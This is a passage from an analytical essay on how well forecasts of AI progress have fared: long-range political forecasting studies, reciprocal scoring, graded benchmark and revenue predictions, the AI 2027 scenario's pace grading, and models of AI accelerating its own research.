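*Alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is harder still to forecast, because the relevant systems don't exist yet and tests on today's models may not apply to them. Human extinction has a clear definition, but nobody would be left to score the forecast. Sempere points out a related problem with bets on extreme success. If AI makes everyone unimaginably rich, a prize for predicting it is worth little, so people have an incentive to bet against it.

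### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Kahneman and Klein considered long-term political events effectively unpredictable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later had data to test this. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked people who followed world politics how likely particular countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about border changes and secessions. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them all in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

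The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Topic and years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later happened. This baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known that share in advance. When forecasting 25 years ahead, specialists had about half the baseline's error on nuclear weapons, but their error on borders was only about an eighth lower than the baseline's, no better than anyone else's.

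The forecasters' ability to rank cases follows a similar pattern. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply by Tetlock and colleagues to commentators, reports how often a country that became a nuclear power had a higher forecast than one that didn't, counting ties as half. For specialists, the figure was 98% at five years and still 97% at 25. For other forecasters, it fell from 93% to 89%. For forecasts about borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

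The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and specialists can check for each. But borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on places as different as Quebec and Eritrea.

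The nuclear result rests on very few events. Only five of the 42 questions at 25 years had positive outcomes, and these came from just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea), because the last two appeared in both rounds. The study also had few forecasters, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists put the chance of a nuclear-armed Iran at 52% on average, compared with 46% for the others, so they were slightly more wrong about the hardest case. Tetlock and colleagues say that expertise would have been worth almost nothing if every country had been as hard as Iran.

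The study is still good evidence against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. An AI forecaster has to decide which of the study's topics her question resembles. Building data centres has known requirements, as a nuclear programme does, so specialists may be able to forecast it some way ahead. Questions about AI's effect on governments are probably more like the border questions.

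Tetlock also asked the 1997 group about nuclear war. Nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of one within ten years, and the others gave 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out in those ten years, their average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. We can't tell from one peaceful period whether 5% or 13% was the better estimate, and forecasts of human extinction have the same problem. The two groups' forecasts for the next century, which stay open until 2097, were almost the same (40% and 42%), so a reader who trusted only the specialists would hardly change her forecast.

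### When no answer will come in time

If a forecast can't be checked soon enough to be useful, a forecaster can look for a *short-run indicator*, an earlier event that should change her estimate of the later one. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts to name such events for long-term AI risk, and scored each event by how informative it would be. Suppose a forecaster gives a disaster a 20% chance, and an indicator with an even chance of appearing would move her to 35% if it appeared and 5% if it didn't. Her uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), where p is her probability of disaster, is now 0.16 and would fall on average to about 0.14. An indicator that moved her only to 22% or 18% would leave her uncertainty almost unchanged, however easy the indicator was to check.

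The 35% and the 5% are themselves untested forecasts, which is a weakness. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call good proxies for long-run outcomes "elusive". Tetlock's long-range study partly tests one indicator, the forecaster's own early record. On nuclear weapons, the group that did better at five years also did better at 25, and on borders the groups scored equally at both points. This gives some reason to trust an early record on the *same* topic, but it rests on only two comparisons.

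Conditional forecasts have different problems. Nobody can score one if its condition never comes true, and even if it does, the result may be little evidence of what the condition caused. Suppose severe and mild epidemics are equally likely and, without a mask mandate, would kill 400,000 and 200,000 people respectively. A mandate would cut deaths by 10% in either case, but the government imposes it in 80% of severe epidemics and only 20% of mild ones. The correct forecast is 324,000 deaths with a mandate and 240,000 without one, even though the mandate always saves lives. Similarly, if governments halt AI development mainly after frightening accidents, a conditional forecast could make halting look dangerous.

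Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, avoid this by asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately and nothing else changed at first. That is the right question for someone choosing a policy, but its answer is usually counterfactual, so forecasts can't be checked against what happened. Reciprocal scoring instead divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and pays each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same. Lazy answers could also match each other, so the method needs at least some forecasters whom the rest trust to make an effort.

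Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. The accuracy group competed for prizes for accurate forecasts. The reciprocal group competed to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The lottery group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible.

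That is a good result for short-range questions. A harder test came in August 2020, when two teams with strong records estimated how many American lives 11 COVID-19 policies and two combinations of them would save. The teams had no contact, but their rankings agreed closely (correlation 0.83). Later research supported some of the rankings, including the low rankings of contact tracing and of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave weaker support to their top-ranked single policy, a stay-at-home order.

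The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which people could check. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The close agreement on policies is therefore weak evidence that either team was right, since people who read the same research can make the same mistake.

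A shared mistake also distorts the incentive. In a model by Karger and colleagues, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize for matching others with weight π. Her best report is

(α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) / (α + π)

If nobody is biased, the two estimates are the same on average and she reports what she believes. But if she believes 30%, expects the others to say 10%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth, she reports 15%. With a larger prize, she would report a number even closer to 10%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to be badly biased, and that large teams will usually find any evidence that one person has. But 7 of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief,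 though on average the difference was small.

### AI systems as forecasters

By November 2026, specialised AI systems matched or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, both on the ForecastBench test and in the Metaculus Cup. General-purpose models were about six months behind. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks to answer, so AI systems make good short-range forecasts far cheaper. But nobody has yet shown that they do as well on conditional or causal questions, or on questions about AI progress or the distant future.

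FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The systems sometimes seemed to misunderstand what a condition was. FRI's researchers expect gradual improvement, but a year later they still thought AI was worse than top human forecasters at conditional questions.

An AI system could answer causal questions by making separate forecasts for many combinations of background conditions, then changing only the policy and forecasting again. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a machine. No study has shown how well this works. To find out, FRI is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can repeatedly reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened otherwise. The real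 world is harder to forecast than a game, but the difference in accuracy between ordinary and causal questions might be similar in both.

Forecasting AI is a special problem because the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress. One explanation is that AI capabilities rise together, so a long list of misses may amount to a single mistake, which gives little reason to expect the error to continue. Another is that good forecasters usually start from how often things happened in the past and adjust slightly. That may be the wrong method for a field that changes this fast, which suggests that the error will continue. FRI's researchers say it doesn't help to tell an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, because the forecaster raises all its estimates without working out what fast progress would imply.

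Long-range forecasts by AI systems are almost untested. Researchers would like to test them by removing all knowledge of recent events from a model and asking it to forecast those events. This would give decades of results at once, but only if no trace of the answers remained in the training data.

### When easy scoring misleads

Forecasting platforms need questions that will eventually have a clear answer, and this affects what people forecast. Sempere looked at a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. Its first questions were about the number of language processing preprints posted by 2030, the contribution of software and information services to American output, and the performance per dollar of graphics chips. He thinks such questions rarely bear on any decision. Funders would learn more from a forecast of whether a particular safety research programme will succeed, but he admits that a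 programme's success makes a worse forecasting question.

The second danger is that people will trust forecasters' answers to hard questions because they did well on easy ones. Tournament organisers find people who forecast the next year well, then ask them about human extinction. Those people may have learned habits that work only at short range, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than most people expect. Sempere's own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the forecasters FRI had chosen for a study of existential risk. Members of both groups had good short-range records, so a reader can't use those records to decide which group to believe. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a forum post about an early tournament, says that the tournament's long-range forecasts read more like opinion polls. That is fair for extinction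 but too harsh for topics like nuclear proliferation, where some long-range forecasts have been tested.

Forecasts that nobody can score can still be useful, since people have to make decisions about those subjects anyway. Sempere warns against replacing probabilities with scenario planning, which may depend even more on knowing the shape of events in advance. A better response is to ask what a forecaster's successes have tested. Suppose someone correctly predicts five rises in benchmark scores and then says that researchers will solve alignment by 2030. If a poor judge of alignment would have been just as likely to get those five predictions right, they are no evidence for the alignment forecast.

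## How forecasts that came due turned out

Since 2021, AI models have improved faster on benchmarks than most forecasters expected. People who predicted when AI would take over a particular kind of work, such as driving, have more often been too early, so applying the same discount to every forecast would not have corrected both errors.

### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his research group started a forecasting contest, described in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, the best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

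According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), AI performance landed in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, so they had been too confident as well as too low. Steinhardt says that he and the experts he talked to also underestimated progress. Later, the median forecast for 2023 in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was too high, at 76.3% against a result of 69.6%. But it missed by 7 points, compared with 38 in the contest's first year.

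The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, argued over them in teams and revised them. They stopped on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved:

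| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across the four benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to a score at least as high as the actual one, and experts gave 24.6%. A calibrated forecaster's average should be about 50% over many benchmarks. But four is a small sample, and the results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all four scores.

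*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) summarises the teams' arguments about longer-range questions. Forecasters who expected slow progress said that *scaling laws*, the regular gains from training larger models on more data, might stop holding, and that AI would then need new breakthroughs. Their opponents replied that progress had already been faster than predicted. The sceptics lowered their forecasts to account for a real uncertainty, but the improvements had arrived by 2025.

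The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. One possible reason they overestimated these technologies but underestimated AI benchmark scores is that a carbon-capture industry has to build plants and find customers, while a benchmark score rises as soon as one laboratory trains a better model.

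Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour simple methods.

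### The LEAP panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes FRI's newer project, which surveys 339 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median forecasts on its questions about AI models have again been too low.

According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the article that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The 2026 forecast was therefore too low by about three problems,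 a smaller surprise than reaching the 2030 score five years early suggests.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps because the set of problems changes over time. He also reviews the forecasts he made as a member of the panel. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

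The panel also forecast METR's 80% task horizon. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and participants knew that the record was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast and close to the other two. Naam, reading METR's chart, put the figure at 4 hours.

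The experts' longer forecasts suggest that their numbers were so low because they expected the measured trend to continue through 2026 and then slow sharply. Going from 1.5 hours to their forecast of 3.4 by the end of 2026 takes about 1.2 doublings in eight months, or one every seven months, which is METR's long-run trend. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes another 1.2 doublings, but over three or four years, or roughly one every three years. These are medians from two questions, so perhaps no single expert believed both. Superforecasters expected 8 hours in 2028, and the public in 2037.

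### When forecasters did well

A different group forecast 2025 much more accurately. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

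| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters had some help from OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model around the time of the survey. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the survey's organisers later updated the reference figures. The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was still good, even from a starting point of 24%. Some of those who underestimated Cybench scores relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

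People who expected continued improvement and forecast only one year ahead came close, so the underestimates were avoidable. But their accuracy is no evidence for their dates for human-level AI. Those who expected it by 2030 did slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance.

Todd names two mistakes behind his own low forecasts. He often forecast a point halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older, slower one, but progress stayed on the faster trend. He also underestimated early gains on hard tests. He had treated a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, but he now thinks it is as large an improvement as a later rise from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Anyone who extends a low score by adding percentage points will forecast too low just before scores climb fastest.

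### An unsolved problem in mathematics

Some forecasts concerned a single achievement instead of a score. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. The survey was the latest of four such surveys since 2016 listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

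In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society called it a milestone in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". Todd thinks full validation could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so the survey's forecast looks far too slow even if this proof contains an error.

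The size of that mistake depends on how much probability the researchers gave to early dates. If the chance were the same every year, someone with a median of 2054 would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of one by the end of 2027, and calls his estimate "woefully off". He discounted a specific anticipated improvement too heavily because he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

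Other forecasts of the same achievement used looser or stricter wording. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assisting in its solution, and the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires a system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI's paper reports that mathematicians and AI models worked on the result together. If the proof is correct, it should therefore count as a success under *Wave 2*'s wording but may never count under Metaculus'.

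### How AI 2027 was graded

A benchmark question tests one quantity, while a scenario contains many connected predictions, all of which its writers can compare with events. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over programming, speed up AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario's early predictions with a *pace multiplier*. A multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is growing as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

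OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted that the leading companies would reach $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months and reached it in October. By this simple measure, its valuation grew at a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, far below the predicted 85%.

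In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65% of the forecast pace. They later raised this to 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Progress may have sped up, but the method also changed. The August grading left out older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where SWE-bench had been one of the worst misses. The February result also depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%.

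Whether task horizons were "on pace" depended on the baseline. The 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

The multiplier also gives new dates for the rest of the scenario. The rise from automated programming to superintelligence takes up 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, the dates Lifland and Kokotajlo report. A pace of 90% would give roughly spring 2027 to spring 2028. Uncertainty in the multiplier alone therefore moves the final date by more than a year.

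This calculation assumes that the later part of the scenario will run late by the same proportion as the earlier part. There are two reasons to doubt that. First, Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in the coming years. When they allowed for this, the dates moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Second, the scenario's 2025 and 2026 events depended mostly on trends that people had already measured, while its 2027 events depend on AI speeding up its own development. The later events could come much later than the multiplier implies if that feedback is weak, or sooner if it is strong.

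One of the slowest quantities graded was *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of AI companies' own researchers and programmers. The later dates depend most on uplift, and averaging it with revenue hides how slow it was. Lifland and colleagues explain that they had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025, so part of its slow pace comes from a wrong starting point rather than slow growth since then.

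The scenario's descriptions of events also had mixed results. Lifland and colleagues think the section for early 2026, on the automation of coding, was very accurate. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but they see no sign that this happened. Overall it was still a good forecast for its first 16 months, and better than the medians of most expert panels. *AI 2027* described the course of events that some of its writers thought most likely, but their median dates were later than the scenario's. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

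### Claims about AI at work

Predictions about AI in ordinary use have a different record. The writer Richard Hanania separates the claim that AI will quickly get much better from the claim that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly been right, which makes it more puzzling that AI has not caused disruption such as faster growth or lost jobs. Todd agrees that AI has not had large effects on employment and output. He and most other forecasters had expected none by now, so they were right about this.

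The best-known failures predicted that AI would take over a whole job or activity:

- **Radiology.** In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would do better than them. Ten years later hospitals still train and employ radiologists, many of whom use AI to help read scans. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.
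- **Driverless cars.** In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo does carry paying passengers without a driver, but only in certain cities.
- **Writing code.** In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. That was not true of the software industry by September. Amodei later said that it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with, which is a much narrower claim.

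In each case AI did improve at the central task of reading images, driving or programming. The forecasts failed because they treated that task as the whole job, or assumed that success in one place meant success everywhere. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and a car has to cope with rare situations that a test drive may never include. Even a forecaster who is confident that the model will improve should apply a separate discount for the chance that it can't do the rest of the job or doesn't work as well elsewhere.

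Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they expected in six months would take between six and 18 months, or up to three times as long. If that ratio held for longer forecasts, a change promised in three years could take nine. If the delay is instead never more than a year, the change would take at most four years. Todd reviews only the last 18 months, which is too short a period to show which is right.

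The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of such predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published dated forecasts about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every January since. His caution about driverless cars has held up well. He also predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, without saying what it would be, and he later counted language models such as ChatGPT as that advance. Successful forecasts of this kind are rare. But many of his forecasts say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and choosing an earlier year makes such a forecast easier to get right, so his score can't be compared directly with those of forecasters who gave probabilities.

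Revenue is the main exception to AI's slow record in the wider world, having grown faster than most of these forecasts. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the growth rates respondents mentioned would have given at most $19.2 billion. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

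Revenue can grow quickly while jobs change little, because customers can pay for a tool without reorganising their work around it. The survey's respondents also forecast what share of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, and the actual share was about 0.6%.

### METR's developer trial

People can even be wrong about how much AI helps them today. *Not So Fast* (Second Thoughts, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task.

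In METR's study, developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. The developers estimated how long each task would take before they knew whether it would allow AI, so the usual tendency to underestimate should have affected both groups of tasks equally. METR also found no sign that the slowdown faded as developers got used to the tools, or that they had worked unusually hard on the tasks without AI.

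The result applied to a narrow group of developers, who worked on mature projects they already knew well and used tools based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They said that on many tasks they were experimenting with AI or using it as much as possible. AI slowed them down less when they used it as they normally would, but it still did not make them faster.

A later METR study, published in February 2026, found that AI sped developers up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, according to Lifland and colleagues. METR thinks the true figure is higher, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study that might forbid them to use it. A forecaster who had treated the 2025 result as a lasting limit would have been wrong within a year. But the gap between what developers felt and what METR measured is a good reason to distrust forecasts that start from users' own estimates of the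 time AI saves them.

### Distance and method in older forecasts

In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues graded a large collection of technology forecasts and found that those over shorter periods were more accurate, and that quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. The second finding agrees with FRI's tournament, where nobody beat simply extending the trend.

The effect of distance doesn't appear in every record. Open Philanthropy analysed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress and found no measurable link between accuracy and either how far ahead people were forecasting or how many forecasters answered a question. Analysts can score only questions that have already come due, so such a study provides little evidence about forecasts for the 2030s or later.

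### Biases in the record

People remember Hinton's and Musk's claims because they were bold and failed. The modest predictions that came true in the same years are mostly forgotten, so the famous claims make AI forecasts look less accurate and more optimistic than they usually were.

Benchmarks create the opposite bias, making old forecasts look too low. Researchers and journalists discuss the tests on which scores are rising and lose interest in the others. Once scores approach 100%, an old forecast can hardly have been too high. On Steinhardt's MATH benchmark, for example, forecasters in 2021 had far more room to guess too low than too high.

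Reviewing forecasts before they are due also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. If a model scores 33% in 2025, a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 is already too low, but a forecast of 90% can't be called too high until 2026 is over. Todd published his review in October 2026, and several of his examples are forecasts for the end of 2026 or for 2030. Some that were too high, perhaps including his own forecast of revenue, will count as misses only later. The forecasts for 2025 don't have this problem, and in those the AI Digest's group predicted benchmarks well but underestimated revenue. I therefore expect Todd's conclusion to hold for mathematics and programming, where the gaps are very large, but to weaken elsewhere.

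Most of the graders also have a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, and they chose which predictions to count and how to average them. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that almost everyone expected progress to be slower than it was supports his side. Brooks, who has long warned against exaggerated claims for AI, also grades his own forecasts. All of them published their original forecasts with dates, so readers can check the grades. FRI's tournament is stronger evidence because it fixed its questions in advance and scored every forecaster by the same rules. It also found that people had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

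## The assumption that AI will speed up its own development

The forecasts with the earliest dates for human-level AI assume that AI systems will take over a growing share of the research that improves them. Better systems would speed up that research, which would produce further improvements sooner. For years forecasters argued about this feedback with very little data from inside AI companies. In November 2026 METR published an estimate based on 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, and within days several forecasters moved their dates earlier.

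### When feedback sustains itself

AI can speed up research without progress running away. What happens depends on how much each gain in AI's ability adds to research output, and on how much harder the next gain is to find. Suppose each doubling of capability, on some agreed measure, multiplies research output by 1.5. Each further doubling needs 1.35 times as much research as the last, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. The time per doubling then changes by a factor of

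1.35 / 1.5 = 0.9

so each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the research needed rises by a factor of 1.8 instead, each doubling takes 20% longer, and progress slows even though AI contributes more every year. Feedback sustains itself only when output grows faster than difficulty.

This leaves out the staff and chips that companies keep adding. These also raise output, so a company's progress can speed up for a while even where the effect of feedback alone would fade.

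Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often model a mix of inputs with a *Cobb–Douglas* function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, then

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, an AI that makes researchers four times as fast only doubles their output, and a tenfold speed-up roughly triples it.

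A faster pace is also different from a pace that keeps rising. If a milestone is ten years away at the old pace and AI doubles that pace once, the milestone arrives in five years. If the pace then doubles again at the start of each new year, the first two years cover six years of progress at the old pace, and the milestone arrives after two and a half years. Evidence that AI has already sped up research supports the five-year date. The earlier date also requires evidence that the speed-up is growing and a reason to expect that growth to continue.

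### How AI 2027 made each doubling shorter

The model behind the AI 2027 scenario had an accelerating trend built in. One of its methods extended METR's task horizons to an estimate of the length a superhuman programmer would need. In some simulated futures every doubling of the horizon took the same time, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

A series like that adds up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes five months, then all the doublings together take

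5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The horizon therefore passes every possible length within 50 months. The first n doublings take 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that the model's dates barely depended on what AI could do at the start. The formula shows why. Here is the time it takes to reach a horizon of 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work, from three starting points:

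| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 3.4 milliseconds | 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

A system a million times weaker reaches the target only 15 months later. The date depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Nobody had measured that 10%, and at 5% the limit would be 100 months instead of 50. titotal also thought the forecast gave too little reason to expect shrinking doublings at all.

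AI 2027's timelines forecast gave two arguments for expecting each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, to take less time than the last. First, people can keep working on a project of any length, so an AI that matches people at everything should have no upper limit on its horizon, and steady exponential growth never reaches an unlimited horizon. Second, long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do, so a system that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year project. In his reply to titotal, co-author Eli Lifland accepted some of the criticism of the modelling but still expected growth to accelerate. The group later replaced the model, and the new one keeps shrinking doubling times as one of its adjustable assumptions.

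Those arguments are a fair reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't establish when. Nobody would expect a system that can only do tasks lasting milliseconds to be on the steep part already. The problem is smaller for realistic starting points, but it remains. If the true horizon is half an hour instead of an hour, the forecast date moves back by about two months under the accelerating model and by five under the steady trend.

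The original model added feedback from AI research separately, with AI speeding up progress as it improved. Forecasters who assume both this feedback and shortening doublings should check that they haven't counted the same acceleration twice, since AI's help with research might be why the doublings get shorter.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

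METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The rate of growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate, depends on what goes into the calculation:

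| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
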